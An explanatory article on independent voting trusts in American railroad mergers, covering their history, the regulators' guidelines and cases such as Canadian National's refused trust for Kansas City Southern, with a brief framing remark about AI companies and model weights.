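# Independent trustees and escrowed control during contested transfers of company control

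## What is a voting trust, and why would anyone put a company's control in one?

A voting trust is an arrangement in which shareholders transfer the title and votes of their shares to a trustee for a time but keep the economic benefit. In the nineteenth century, creditors of bankrupt American railroads used voting trusts to keep control of a company with people they trusted. In the twentieth, a railroad that had bought another could have an outsider hold the acquired company's votes until the regulator decided whether to approve the purchase. Similar arrangements have since been used in broadcasting and defence contracting.

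The question now comes up for companies that build powerful AI systems, because they too can face a takeover fight or a dispute with a government. Whoever controls such a company controls its model weights, which are the numbers an AI system has learned. These are stored as files that anyone with access and suitable hardware can run or copy. Trustees have a long record with railroads, but it is an open question how much of that record applies to an asset that can be copied.

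### The months between paying and owning

In many industries a buyer may not take control of a company until a regulator agrees. For American railroads the regulator is the Surface Transportation Board (STB), which succeeded the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1996, and its review is slow. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on major mergers (2026), the STB tells applicants to give notice three to six months before they file. After the filing, the statute allows thirty days for a public notice, a year for evidence and ninety days for a decision, according to Pittman's *The Strange Career of Independent Voting Trusts in U.S. Rail Mergers* (2016). If everyone uses the time allowed, the process takes between a year and a half and two years.

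Somebody has to hold the votes in the target (the company the buyer seeks to control) during those months. If the buyer has already paid, the old shareholders have no further stake in the company and no reason to vote well. If the buyer holds the votes, it has what regulators call premature control, meaning influence over the target before the required approval. A promise not to use the votes does not obviously solve this problem. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, identified control of a company with the actual power to select its board of directors. A buyer with a majority of the votes has that power even if it never uses it, so the votes go to a third person.

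The buyer could avoid the problem by waiting for approval before buying. The ICC said very little about why buyers should not have to wait. Pittman, an economist at the US Justice Department, reviewed the decisions and found that the closest thing to a rationale was a 1930 dissent by ICC Commissioner Farrell. Farrell wrote that a railroad that had to apply before buying would advertise its intention, and the stock price would rise until the purchase no longer made sense. Pittman restates this argument in terms of modern finance. A bidder spends money finding and valuing a target, but once the bid is public, other investors and rival bidders can use that information for free. The bidder may then win only by overpaying, and fewer companies will look for good mergers.

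The argument fits Farrell's own case, a quiet purchase of stock, better than it fits a public offer, where the announcement reveals the buyer's intentions anyway. A trust still helps a public bidder by letting it complete the purchase in weeks, so that rivals do not have a year and a half to organise a better offer.

### What a share carries

A share gives its holder a vote, a claim on dividends and the proceeds if it is sold. People usually hold these rights together, so they seldom think of them as separable. Means gave the example of a child who inherits a business. The child has nearly all the interest in the business but almost no power over it, and the guardian has great power over it, perhaps without any interest. He proposed reserving "ownership" for the interest and "control" for the power.

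A voting trust uses a contract to separate votes from ownership in the same way. In *The Validity of Voting Trust Provisions in Recent Railroad Reorganizations*, Burr (1896) described it as a device that gives trustees legal title and leaves the real owners with every right of a shareholder except the vote. In *Legal Characteristics and Consequences of Voting Trusts*, Gose (1945) noted that the trustee has new share certificates issued in his own name, so the company's books list him as the shareholder. In exchange, he gives the depositing shareholders trust certificates, which entitle the holder to the dividends and sale value of the shares in trust, but not to the votes.

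Burr printed in full a certificate from the Erie Railroad's voting trust of 1896. The holder was to receive payments equal to any dividends the trustees collected, and shares at some later date. Until then the trustees had every right in the stock, and the certificate stated that "no voting right passes by or under this certificate".

The party that creates the trust is the settlor. In a takeover that is usually the bidder, which explains why so much turns on whether the trustee is independent, that is, free of any tie that would let the bidder or the owner direct how he votes. The settlor picks him and writes his instructions. (What makes a trust valid in law, and what breaks it, is a later subject.)

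A voting trust is similar to an escrow, in which a third party holds an asset and may release it only when stated conditions are met. For example, a lawyer may hold the payment for a house until the deed is signed. The escrow holder's main duty is to wait. A voting trustee also waits for a stated event before giving up the shares, but in the meantime he has to decide how to vote them in director elections. This requires judgement, which is another reason the choice of trustee matters.

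### An invented takeover

Suppose a railroad has 10 million shares, which trade at 75 each. A larger railroad offers 100 a share in a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. The target's board objects, which makes the bid hostile. The board cannot stop shareholders from selling, though it may have other defences. For simplicity, suppose every shareholder accepts.

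Before the offer closes, the bidder signs an agreement with a trustee. On the closing day, the bidder pays 1 billion and receives a trust certificate, while the shares go straight to the trustee, so the bidder never holds the votes. The target's managers and directors keep running the railroad, as in the arrangement the Surface Transportation Board describes, with the trustee as its only shareholder. If the target pays a dividend of 2 a share during the review, the trustee passes 20 million to the bidder.

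If the regulator then approves the merger, the bidder surrenders its certificate, takes the shares and can choose the board for the first time. If the regulator refuses, the trust agreement requires someone to sell the shares, usually the trustee, or the bidder under the trustee's supervision. Buyers know that the sale is forced and that the merger will not happen. Suppose they pay 80. The bidder recovers 800 million of its billion, and after counting the dividends it has lost 180 million, before interest on whatever it borrowed.

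| | Votes | Dividends | Sale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | Old shareholders | Old shareholders | Old shareholders |
| During the review | Trustee | Bidder | Bidder |
| After approval | Bidder | Bidder | Bidder |
| After refusal and sale | New buyers | New buyers | New buyers; the bidder has the 80 a share they paid |

The old shareholders got their 100 on the closing day and keep it whatever the regulator does. They never had to form a view on the odds of approval. This makes the trust a useful weapon in a hostile bid, since a board that tells its shareholders "the regulators will never allow it" is describing somebody else's problem. The bidder carries the whole risk. (It would also keep the gain if the shares sold for 110.)

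Most industries divide the risk differently. Shareholders keep their shares until regulators approve the deal, and the merger contract may include a reverse termination fee, which the bidder pays the target if the deal fails, for example because regulators refuse approval. When AT&T abandoned its purchase of T-Mobile USA in 2011, it owed the seller $3 billion in cash and, by Pittman's figures, radio spectrum worth at least another $1 billion. Pittman thinks that such fees and similar clauses serve every legitimate purpose of a railroad voting trust, and that the trusts are probably no longer needed.

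That may be right for the two companies, but the outcome for the shareholders is different. If the invented case includes a fee of 5 a share and the price again settles at 80, the bidder loses 5 a share instead of 20, or 18 after dividends. The shareholders still own stock worth 80 in a company that is 5 a share richer, which is better than 75. But a trust would have given them 100 a year and a half earlier.

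A trust also closes off the other common route to control, the proxy contest, in which rival camps seek shareholders' votes to replace the board. (A proxy lets someone vote another person's shares without taking title to them.) Means recounts a famous contest at Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had 14.5 per cent of the votes and wanted to remove the chairman, Colonel Stewart. Stewart had the board's support and courted the 16,000 employees who owned stock. Four days before the election both sides were claiming a majority, and Rockefeller finally won with 59 per cent of the votes outstanding. A contest like that can't happen while one trustee holds most of the shares, because his votes decide the election.

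### From creditors' device to regulators' device

Voting trusts were originally used to reorganise railroads. Pittman gives the reorganisation of the Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railroad, between 1859 and 1862, as an early well-documented case. According to Lamoreaux and Philips Sawyer's *Voting Trusts and Antitrust* (2019), J. P. Morgan first tried a voting trust in 1886, on the bankrupt Philadelphia and Reading. After the panic of 1893 put much of the railroad industry into receivership, voting trusts became a standard part of reorganising the railroads.

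The bondholders wanted a voting trust because they had agreed to take less income, yet the shareholders, whose stock was by then worth a fraction of its face value, would still elect the board. Burr observed that the bondholders did not want to leave control of a railroad to a changing majority of its stockholders, and wanted people they trusted to hold the votes. At the Erie, three trustees, including Morgan, held them.

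The trustees were to return the shares after 1 December 1900 if the company had by then paid a 4 per cent dividend on its first preferred stock within a single year. Otherwise the trust would continue until it did. Burr immediately saw that the trustees could put off the end of their own power indefinitely, because they elected the directors, who decided whether to pay a dividend. The trustees also appointed their own successors. In the invented takeover, the trust ends when a regulator makes a decision over which the trustee has no say, so the trustee cannot prolong its own control in this way.

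Standard Oil also used trusts, because Ohio law barred it from owning stock in other companies. Lamoreaux and Philips Sawyer describe how it had the shareholders of a New York refiner transfer their shares to one of its officers as trustee in 1872, and by 1882 had gathered all its holdings under a single board of trustees. The "trust" in "antitrust" comes from this arrangement. Morgan's railroad trusts proved hard to leave. When the one over the Southern Railway expired in 1902, he asked the certificate holders to extend it, and most did. The New York Stock Exchange then listed the new certificates and dropped the old ones, so the owners of the 183,938 shares that were not extended held certificates they could not readily sell or borrow against.

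According to Pittman, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means objected in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that unscrupulous managers could use a voting trust to escape the owners' control. Means had given examples the year before. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad set up a $90 million company called Pennroad, placed its stock in a voting trust and invited the railroad's shareholders to buy the certificates. Shareholders who did so put up the money but had no say, even as a group, in what became of it. The trust over New York's Interborough subway company ran for five years and could be renewed five times without asking the certificate holders, so it could last thirty years.

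Means was less hostile to voting trusts than this suggests. He thought they separated control from ownership more completely than any other legal device he had surveyed, and more honestly, because the trustees had openly accepted the job. He guessed that large companies seldom used them because people who want control may not want the liabilities. His point about openness is fair, but the Erie agreement is evidence against him on responsibility. Its trustees promised to use their best judgement in choosing directors, then disclaimed liability for everything except their own individual malfeasance.

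State legislatures eventually compromised by allowing irrevocable voting trusts for a fixed number of years, at most ten in New York. By then regulators had also begun to use trusts. Morgan and Standard Oil had used them to bring companies under common control, but officials saw that a trustee with no ties to either side could keep two companies apart. In 1914 the Justice Department made the Morgan interests behind the New Haven railroad give up their stock in the Boston & Maine, with independent trustees in charge until new owners were found for the shares.

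The ICC took up the idea in 1929, after it found that the Baltimore & Ohio had broken antitrust law by buying stock in a competitor, the Wheeling & Lake Erie. The Baltimore & Ohio transferred the stock to a trustee for eventual sale, which satisfied the ICC because the votes were now held by someone "independent of the present holders of the stock and of the other defendants". A year later the ICC accepted the same remedy for the railroad's purchase of stock in the Western Maryland, where the main violation was failing to ask first. Farrell's dissent came in this second case. Both times the trust was used to remedy a purchase that the railroad should not have made. Later bidders realized that they could set up a trust in advance and buy with the ICC's blessing.

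## How have railroad bidders used independent voting trusts?

The Baltimore & Ohio's trust for its Western Maryland stock lasted about 36 years. The railroad had bought roughly 43.9 per cent of Western Maryland in 1927, and by 1932 the Chase National Bank held that stock as trustee. Federal judge Dumbauld (1968) described the trust's terms in *Pittsburgh & Lake Erie Railroad v. United States*. Chase had to use its best judgement in choosing directors and keep the management of the two railroads entirely separate. It could not elect anyone who served both companies unless the ICC agreed, and only the ICC or a court could dissolve the trust.

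The ICC dissolved the trust in 1968 so that the Baltimore & Ohio and its new parent, the Chesapeake & Ohio, could take control of the Western Maryland. The parent had bought another 20.83 per cent outside the trust, which gave the two railroads 64.73 per cent, and the city of Hagerstown objected that they had obtained control unlawfully. Dumbauld disagreed. He reasoned that whoever can elect the board controls a company, and that Chase held enough stock to do that. Unless Chase had colluded with the owners, which nobody alleged, the trust had "sterilized" the stock.

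The ICC had not always been so strict about who could vote shares held in trust. In a case that reached the courts in 1955, it had held that the Baltimore & Ohio, as the real owner, could vote the shares in favour of a plan put to the Western Maryland's shareholders. Weinfeld (1955), in *Wood v. United States*, objected that the trust agreement clearly gave the votes to the trustee. His fellow judges sided with the ICC on this point, though the court annulled the ICC's order for another reason. Weinfeld's objection seems right, because if the owner can step in for important votes, the trustee controls the company only on routine matters.

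By then trusts were common. In 1932 the ICC had told the Pennsylvania Railroad that it would approve the company's plans for New England only if the company sold its New Haven stock or gave it to ICC-approved independent trustees. Pittman lists further cases from the 1940s and 1950s, and by 1958 the ICC was describing voting trusts as a long-accepted way for one railroad to hold another's stock lawfully. But it insisted that a trust be "an actual divestiture of control", so most of the argument in these cases was about the wording of the contract.

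By Canadian Pacific's own count, which Pittman repeats, the ICC and the STB accepted all 144 voting trusts proposed to them between 1980 and 2016. Canadian Pacific was trying to buy Norfolk Southern at the time and wanted approval for its own trust, so it had reason to make trusts look routine. The count also appears to leave out proposals that never got a ruling, so a bidder that expected a refusal could withdraw without lowering the acceptance rate. In 1994 Illinois Central proposed a trust for Kansas City Southern under which its own officers would become officers of the target during the review. The Surface Transportation Board (2016) told Congress in a letter that the ICC raised numerous questions and took the then-rare step of asking for public comment, and that the companies dropped the deal before it ruled.

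### The guidelines, and one trust that followed them

The ICC wrote down its practice in October 1979, in guidelines that the Surface Transportation Board still uses (49 CFR Part 1013). They are about a page long, and their provisions nearly always use the word "should".

Canadian National Railway's *Voting Trust Agreement* (1998) with the Bank of New York is a good example of how lawyers drafted voting trusts. Canadian National was buying Illinois Central in a friendly deal. It offered $39 a share in cash for 46,051,761 shares, according to its *Tender Offer Statement on Schedule 14D-1* (1998), or about $1.8 billion for roughly three-quarters of the company. It would then acquire the rest through a merger.

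Under the guidelines, a bidder should set up the trust before it buys a controlling block. Canadian National therefore agreed to have the agent collecting the tendered shares send them straight to the bank. It also promised to hand over any further Illinois Central shares as soon as it got them.

The trustee and the settlor should have no officers or directors in common, and no business arrangements that could suggest the settlor controls the trustee. The Canadian National Railway agreement is stricter and rules out all business dealings apart from the trust itself. It lets the bank hold up to 5 per cent of Canadian National's voting stock as an investment, but Canadian National may not buy any of the bank's. One tie is unavoidable because somebody has to pay the trustee, and Canadian National paid the bank's fees and legal costs.

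The trust and the choice of trustee should also be irrevocable while the trust lasts. Otherwise a settlor who disliked the trustee's vote could take the shares back, or threaten to. Canadian National gave up the power to revoke the trust and the power to replace the trustee, with an exception for a trustee who breaks the agreement.

Under the Part 1013 guidelines, the trustee should vote with "complete independence" from the settlor and should not use the votes to make the target depend on the settlor or to link the two companies. This is the least specific part of the guidelines, and the Canadian National agreement covers voting at greater length than any other topic in them.

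The trustee passes cash dividends to the settlor, which is the bidder. Dividends in any other form, such as new shares, stay in the trust on the same terms as the original stock. Otherwise, dividends paid in voting shares would gradually give the bidder the votes that the trust is meant to withhold from it.

The last question is what ends the trust. The agreement should name the events, such as a sale of all the stock to an unconnected buyer or a decision by the STB to let the settlor take control. The settlor should not be able to bring those events about except by applying to the STB. Canadian National's agreement provided for approval, refusal and a sale in the meantime:

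- If the STB approved the merger on terms Canadian National could accept, the bank would hand over the shares.
- If the STB refused, or had not approved by the end of 2000, Canadian National would have two years to sell the shares, longer if the STB allowed. After that the bank would sell them for cash at a price it thought reasonable.
- Canadian National could sell the shares to an unconnected buyer at any time, whatever stage the review had reached.

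The trust would end no later than 13 March 2003, when the bank would return the shares to the certificate holders if the law allowed it. The right to sell the shares early fits poorly with the guideline on who controls the end of the trust. But a sale to an unrelated buyer can't give the bidder control of the target, so it does little harm to the trust's purpose.

A railroad could ask the regulator's staff for an informal, non-binding opinion on whether its trust would work. Canadian National asked for one in February 1998 and received it in about two weeks. The merger took until May 1999. A bidder using a trust had to file a copy, and one that failed to do so would normally lose its merger application.

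### How neutral was the Bank of New York?

The agreement required the bank to vote, so it could not avoid trouble by abstaining. It also specified how the bank had to vote on most of the important questions.

| Matter before Illinois Central's shareholders | The bank's vote |
|---|---|
| The merger with Canadian National | For |
| A board election between a slate that backed the merger and one that opposed it | For the slate that backed it |
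| A rival merger, a sale of most of the assets or a liquidation | Against, while the merger agreement was in force |
| A step needed for Canadian National to sell the shares | For |
| An act that would break the merger agreement | Never for |
| A Canadian National officer, director or nominee as a director | Never for, unless the STB approved |
| Anything else | The bank's own choice |

Even where the bank had a choice, it had to consider the certificate holders as investors in Illinois Central, ignoring their interests in any other railroad. Suppose Illinois Central could win grain traffic from Canadian National by cutting its rates. Canadian National now had a claim on the profits of both companies and might prefer that neither cut rates. The bank had to consider only whether the traffic was worth having for Illinois Central and, if it was, favour directors who would pursue it.

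The Surface Transportation Board's staff reviewed a draft of the agreement, and the Board attached their opinion to its letter to Congress. The staff listed the duty to vote for the merger and against incompatible transactions, and saw nothing wrong with it. They thought the standard for the bank's discretionary votes and the bar on Canadian National's people were enough to let the bank act independently.

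The bank had promised to take Canadian National's side, so the staff plainly did not mean that it was neutral about who should own Illinois Central. They wanted to prevent premature control, and a trustee can support a merger without letting the bidder run the railroad. There is a fair case for drawing the line there, because once Canadian National had paid for the shares, a trustee free to merge the company with someone else would have been risking Canadian National's money. The STB could also still refuse the merger however the bank voted.

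The case is weaker for the last quarter of the shares. If the cash offer was fully subscribed, the bank would hold about three-quarters of the votes on the merger, and it had already agreed to vote yes. As trustee, it would outvote the remaining shareholders with no power to consider whether the terms were good enough for them.

The election clause is harder to defend, because under it owning a railroad can't be kept separate from running it. Suppose Illinois Central's directors turned against the merger during the review and a rival slate ran on a promise to complete it. The bank would have to elect that slate, even though the new directors would choose the managers and set the budget of a railroad that was supposed to be independent of Canadian National. Canadian National's own people couldn't serve as directors, but the whole slate would have been elected because it supported the company's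 deal.

The rule against breaking the merger agreement raises the same difficulty. Such agreements usually limit what a target may do before closing, such as how much it may borrow. Under the trust, the bank could not vote for anything that would have broken those limits, even after the merger had gone through and only the STB's approval remained. The bidder therefore kept some influence over the target after the transfer of the votes.

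The bank's own position was not completely secure either. If it committed a "material violation" of the agreement, it would lose the trusteeship as soon as a successor was in place, and Canadian National would choose the successor. The staff acknowledged that this limited the independence or irrevocability of the trust, but accepted it because they expected a trustee to defend its rights if the settlor used a supposed violation as a pretext. That is a lot to expect of a bank collecting an ordinary fee, though Canadian National had to pay the bank's costs in any lawsuit over the trust, so resisting would have cost the bank little.

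With the STB's written approval, a certificate holder could also tell the bank how to vote. The Baltimore & Ohio had been allowed to do much the same with its Western Maryland stock, but this agreement provided for it openly and required the regulator's consent beforehand.

The agreement barred the bidder's executives from the target's board but did not stop the target's chief executive from joining the bidder. During the 1998 deal, Hunter Harrison left his job as chief executive of Illinois Central and became chief operating officer of Canadian National. According to the Surface Transportation Board, neither the staff opinion nor the decision approving the merger addressed the move.

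A trustee has even less power over how the bidder runs its own business. As Pittman points out, the bidder's shareholders now own the target's profits too, so they will not want their managers to compete too hard with the target. They may also want traffic sent over the target's lines even when another railroad would carry it more efficiently. Both incentives remain even if the trustee is fully independent, because they come from the target's dividends and sale value, which a voting trust is designed to leave with the bidder.

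### Goodrich buys a trucking company

The trust in the 1969 Goodrich fight did not hold the target's shares. In January, Northwest Industries, a conglomerate that owned about 99 per cent of the Chicago & North Western Railway, announced that it would offer its own securities for the stock of the tyre maker B. F. Goodrich. A railroad's owner needed the ICC's permission to take control of another carrier, but not to buy a tyre maker. On 4 March Goodrich bought Motor Freight Corporation, a trucking company that the ICC regulated, and three days later it told the ICC that Northwest could not lawfully acquire Goodrich without approval.

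Goodrich had bought the trucking company Motor Freight to bring in the ICC, but Northwest quickly found a way around this, according to the appeal court's account in *The B. F. Goodrich Company v. Northwest Industries, Inc* (Adams, 1970). By 10 March Northwest had replied that it would either sell Motor Freight at the moment it took control of Goodrich or put the trucking company under an independent voting trustee until it found a buyer. It sent the ICC a draft agreement with an unconnected bank in Washington and offered to make any changes the ICC suggested. In April the ICC refused to investigate, and observed that it had previously treated stock in an independent trust as stock the owner no longer controlled.

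Goodrich went to court with a clever argument. Northwest could not give the control of Motor Freight to a trustee until it had that control itself, so for at least an instant it would control a second carrier without permission. The trial judge, Steel (1969), in *B. F. Goodrich Co. v. Northwest Industries, Inc*, was unmoved. He thought the ICC had regarded any such moment of control as trivial, or as something the trust would cure at once, and he noted that the ICC's job was to correct violations rather than punish them. He dismissed the case because Congress had left questions of control to the ICC. The appeal court agreed that Goodrich could not enforce the statute itself. (The guidelines of 1979 avoid the puzzle by having the bidder set up the trust first.)

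The trust let Northwest pay Goodrich's shareholders as soon as enough of them accepted its offer, without waiting for a full ICC review. The offer had been extended to 11 August 1969, and a full review could easily have lasted longer. Northwest still did not get the company. In April it had owned only about 700,000 of Goodrich's 13.8 million shares, and by the time of the appeal ruling a year later, the offer had ended and Northwest was saying that it might make another. The trust also did not settle the government's separate antitrust case, in which another judge let the bid continue on condition that Northwest keep Goodrich as a separate, viable business.

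### Cash by Christmas for Santa Fe

Union Pacific's 1994 attempt to buy Santa Fe is the clearest example of how a bidder could use early payment. Santa Fe had already agreed to merge with Burlington Northern, for Burlington Northern stock, once the ICC approved. Santa Fe's shareholders were to vote on the deal in mid-November. On 9 November, Union Pacific made a new proposal that included a voting trust.

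Union Pacific's *Schedule 14D-1 Amendment No. 2* (1994) contains promotional material it sent to Santa Fe's shareholders, including a checklist that favoured its offer over Burlington Northern's on every point. Union Pacific offered $17.50 a share in cash for about 57 per cent of the company, roughly $2 billion in all, and its own stock for the rest. Shareholders could receive the cash before the end of December. Burlington Northern offered stock worth $16.19 for each Santa Fe share, and shareholders might have to wait another year and a half to two and a half years for the ICC before they received it.

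Union Pacific's offer was $1.31 a share higher, and the trust widened the gap in value because Union Pacific could pay shareholders before the ICC ruled. If a shareholder thought the Burlington Northern merger had an 80 per cent chance of approval, and that Santa Fe stock would fall to $12 if the ICC refused it (both numbers are invented), Burlington Northern's offer was worth 0.8 × $16.19 + 0.2 × $12, or about $15.35. Union Pacific's cash was then better by $2.15, and the advantage was larger for shareholders who were more doubtful about approval. The trust also made Union Pacific's lateness matter less, since it could start its ICC case after Burlington Northern and still pay first.

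In the checklist, Santa Fe's shareholders were promised "no risk" from the ICC's review of a merger with Union Pacific. That was true for the shares to be bought with cash, but less so for the other 43 per cent, which would be exchanged for Union Pacific stock. If the ICC later refused the merger and Union Pacific had to sell Santa Fe at a loss, the shareholders who had received that stock would bear part of the loss.

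The offer also required the ICC's staff to approve the trust on terms Union Pacific could accept, Santa Fe's shareholders to turn down Burlington Northern, and Santa Fe's board to sign a merger agreement. The board had so far declined even to meet. Union Pacific's president, Dick Davidson, wrote to Santa Fe's chairman that the trust was meant to remove the risk of ICC review, and that refusing to talk about it violated the directors' duties. Perhaps the trust's main use in the fight was to keep the board from citing regulatory delay as a reason for shareholders to prefer the deal it had already signed.

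The draft trust agreement favored the bidder more than Canadian National's did four years later. Southwest Bank of St. Louis was to vote for the merger, use its "best efforts" to complete it and to stop any rival deal, and elect directors as the merger agreement specified. The draft was open to negotiation, so these terms may have been only an opening position.

Burlington Northern eventually acquired Santa Fe. The Surface Transportation Board dates the ICC's decision on their merger to 16 August 1995, nine months after Union Pacific had warned Santa Fe's shareholders that it could take at least twice that long. Early payment is worth less to shareholders if the regulator decides quickly, so Union Pacific stood to gain from its estimate of a long delay.

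### Conrail and the limits of speed

CSX and Norfolk Southern fought over Conrail in 1996 and 1997. During the fight, CSX had a voting trust with Deposit Guaranty National Bank as trustee, under an amended agreement dated 18 December 1996. The STB did not decide the case until July 1998, so CSX could pay for Conrail shares up to nineteen months before it was allowed to control the railroad.

But a rival railroad can set up a trust too, and then both bidders can pay early and the contest again depends on price and the support of the target's board. The two railroads bidding for Conrail ended up dividing it between them, with effect from 1 June 1999 (Summy, *Voting Trusts*).

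Trusts may matter more when the rival bidder is not a railroad. An investment fund that owns no railroads can buy one without STB approval, so it can pay as soon as its offer closes. A railroad that can't use a trust has to offer something extra to make up for the delay. Summy reports that Canadian National went further during its later bid for Kansas City Southern, arguing that without trusts, a railroad looking for a buyer would always prefer the quicker deal with an outsider. That is too strong, since a seller might well wait a year for a much higher price.

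All of this depended on the regulator accepting the trust quickly. Canadian National waited only two weeks for a letter from the staff. In 2001 the STB changed the procedure for mergers between the largest railroads. Its members must now approve the trust after public comment and decide whether using it is consistent with the public interest.

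## When does a regulator refuse a voting trust?

Since July 2001, a large American railroad that wants to buy another through a voting trust has had to pass two tests under 49 CFR 1180.4(b)(4)(iv) (Federal Register, 2001). Applicants must explain how the trust would keep them from gaining unlawful control, and why using it would be "consistent with the public interest", given the merger they are about to propose. The Surface Transportation Board (STB) takes public comments, lets the applicants reply, and then decides whether to allow the trust.

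Under the control test, which comes from the older Part 1013 guidelines, the STB considers whether the trust prevents premature control. Under the public-interest test, which was new, the STB considers whether the bidder should own the target at all before the merger has been examined, even if a trustee has every vote. A well-drafted trust can therefore pass the control test and still fail the public-interest test, as Canadian National's did in 2021.

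The rule covers only mergers between Class I railroads, the largest category. Smaller deals stayed under the guidelines.

### Fewer railroads, fewer buyers

In December 1999, Canadian National and Burlington Northern Santa Fe gave notice that they planned to combine. In response, the Surface Transportation Board (STB) opened a review of merger policy with *Public Views on Major Rail Consolidations* (2000). Pittman counts more than two dozen Class I railroads in 1980, fourteen in 1991 and seven by 2016. The STB feared that another round of mergers would leave two railroads for all of the United States and Canada. Recent mergers had disrupted service, and the industry had little surplus track left for mergers to eliminate. The STB decided that future merger applicants should carry a heavier burden.

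The STB's main worry about voting trusts was the sale that follows a refused merger. When the ICC turned down the merger of Santa Fe and Southern Pacific, at least two other Class I railroads wanted to buy Southern Pacific out of its trust. By 2001 the STB thought there might be no acceptable railroad buyer left. A regulator in that position has a reason to approve a merger it would otherwise refuse.

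The STB also wanted buyers to remain free to abandon a merger. It usually approves large mergers with conditions, such as letting a competitor run trains over some of the merged company's track. A bidder can decline those conditions if it has not yet paid for the target, but once it has bought the target through a trust, it can decline only by selling it, possibly at a heavy loss. The STB told future applicants that a trust was "a privilege, not a right" and that it expected to allow trusts only rarely.

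CSX objected that the rule would give investors from outside the industry, who need no STB approval, an enormous advantage in a hostile takeover. The STB said it understood the concern but adopted the rule. It conceded only that a hostile bid from outside the industry might make a trust more appropriate.

The new rules included an exemption for Kansas City Southern, one of the smaller Class I railroads. If it merged with another Class I railroad, the STB would apply the pre-2001 rules unless somebody showed why it should not. Objectors had to file within ten days of the companies' notice. The STB reasoned that such a merger would not necessarily affect the industry as much as one between other Class I railroads, but that it could not judge every possible partner in advance. Twenty years later two railroads bid for Kansas City Southern, and the STB applied the exemption to only one of the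 bids.

### Two plans to move the managers

Even if a trustee holds every vote, the bidder may still gain influence if its own people run the target. Illinois Central's 1994 plan for Kansas City Southern would have used this arrangement, but the companies dropped the deal before the ICC could rule on it.

In November 2015, Canadian Pacific made an unsolicited bid for Norfolk Southern, the first proposal for a Class I merger since the new rule. As Pittman describes it, the plan reversed the usual trust. Canadian Pacific would buy Norfolk Southern's shares, place its own railroad's shares in the trust, and immediately install its chief executive, Hunter Harrison, at Norfolk Southern. Harrison had moved from Illinois Central to Canadian National in 1998.

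This arrangement formally met the control test. The law forbids controlling two railroads without approval, and Canadian Pacific's owners would have controlled only Norfolk Southern while a trustee held the votes of Canadian Pacific. But Harrison would have arrived at Norfolk Southern knowing Canadian Pacific's costs, customers and plans, and he could reasonably hope to run both railroads after the merger. The trustee would have had no power over him, because it would have held votes only in Canadian Pacific. And if the STB had refused the merger, Norfolk Southern would have spent the review under a chief executive chosen by the bidder.

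Norfolk Southern published a paper by two former STB commissioners, who thought the STB was unlikely to accept either the trust or the merger. Union Pacific and Burlington Northern Santa Fe also opposed the deal. Canadian Pacific asked the STB for a ruling on the trust in March 2016, the Justice Department filed its opposition on 8 April, and Canadian Pacific gave up within days. Pittman suggests that the department's arguments may have been decisive, but his colleagues wrote them, so he is not a neutral judge. Canadian Pacific blamed the political and economic climate. The STB never ruled, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a trust over the bidder's own railroad.

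### The contest for Kansas City Southern

In March 2021 Canadian Pacific agreed to buy Kansas City Southern and hold it in a trust during the regulatory review. A month later Canadian National made a higher offer, also with a trust. Canadian National calculated that its offer was 21 per cent higher than Canadian Pacific's and 45 per cent above the share price before either bid, and that it would require about $19.3 billion of new debt. Kansas City Southern's board judged the new offer superior and accepted it in May in place of Canadian Pacific's.

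Although the two trust agreements were almost the same, different rules applied to them, according to the Surface Transportation Board's *Canadian National Railway Company, Grand Trunk Corporation, and CN's Rail Operating Subsidiaries* (2021).

| | Canadian Pacific's trust | Canadian National's trust |
|---|---|---|
| The two networks | Meet end to end | Overlap on some routes |
| Rules | Pre-2001, under the exemption | 2001 |
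| Control test | Passed, after some changes | Passed, apart from a gap the companies could probably fix |
| Public-interest test | Did not apply | Failed |
| Ruling | Approved, May 2021 | Refused, August 2021 |

Canadian National had itself said that the 2001 rules governed its bid. The STB agreed, because the exemption made little sense for two railroads that competed directly.

The STB found that Canadian National's trustee would be independent and the trust irrevocable, which was enough to prevent a control violation. The trust papers did have a gap, though the STB did not base its refusal on it. Canadian National and its target would need to talk about the merger application, the traffic they exchanged as connecting railroads, and financial reporting. The STB had made Canadian Pacific's trustee explicitly responsible for ensuring that such talks did not compromise the target's independence,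 but Canadian National's papers contained no such clause.

Canadian National argued that the merger would benefit the public and that the chance to realise those benefits would "vanish" without a trust. The STB replied that it had to decide whether the trust itself served the public, and that the merger did not need one. The merger agreement allowed the companies to drop the trust and carry on. Canadian National also said that the STB should respect Kansas City Southern's choice of partner and let the market decide. In the STB's view, the choice of partner was a private interest, and a high price could be a bad sign because a bidder may pay more when it expects less competition afterwards. Many of the letters supporting the bid used the same sentence, which praised the trust because it "benefits KCS shareholders". The STB concluded that the trust benefited only Kansas City Southern and Canadian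 National.

The two railroads admitted that they competed for the same customers along about 70 miles between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. They also ran parallel north-south lines through the middle of the country. Canadian National offered to sell the Louisiana line if the merger went through, and made a further, confidential pledge for the period of the trust. The STB would not count promises the public had not had a chance to test. It stressed that it was deciding only that Canadian National should not own its competitor before anyone had determined how serious the overlap was.

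The Surface Transportation Board (STB) thought a forced sale was more likely than in earlier cases, partly because the 2001 rules made merger approval harder. Overlapping routes also meant more conditions on approval, and Canadian National might sell Kansas City Southern rather than accept them. It could then avoid buyers who would compete hard with it, or break the company up. Canadian National promised to keep the company in one piece, but the STB found the promise vague.

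Canadian National also risked a large loss. If Kansas City Southern's price had fallen back to its level before the bids, a buyer who had paid a 45 per cent premium would have lost 31 per cent of its outlay. The STB feared that such a loss would push the railroad to raise rates or cut service. The deal might also drive Canadian Pacific, which would then be by far the smallest of the large railroads, to find a partner, leaving even fewer buyers.

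After the refusal, Kansas City Southern's shareholders could still have waited for the STB to judge the merger, as shareholders in most industries wait for a regulator. But Canadian Pacific had returned on 10 August with an offer of $300 a share. Railway Age's *STB Unanimously Rejects CN-KCS Voting Trust. CPKC Back in Play* pointed out that Canadian Pacific already had an approved trust and the easier pre-2001 rules. It could pay shareholders long before Canadian National could, and was more likely to win approval afterwards. Canadian Pacific got the company, and the combined railroad is now Canadian Pacific Kansas City. The STB insisted that it favoured neither bidder. That fairly describes its reasoning, but its ruling on who could hold the shares during the review in practice decided who would own the railroad.

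### Why a perfect trustee is not enough

The competition finding rests on the argument that the bidder still owns the target's profits, however independent the trustee is. The Justice Department first put this argument to the STB in the Norfolk Southern case, and Pittman develops it.

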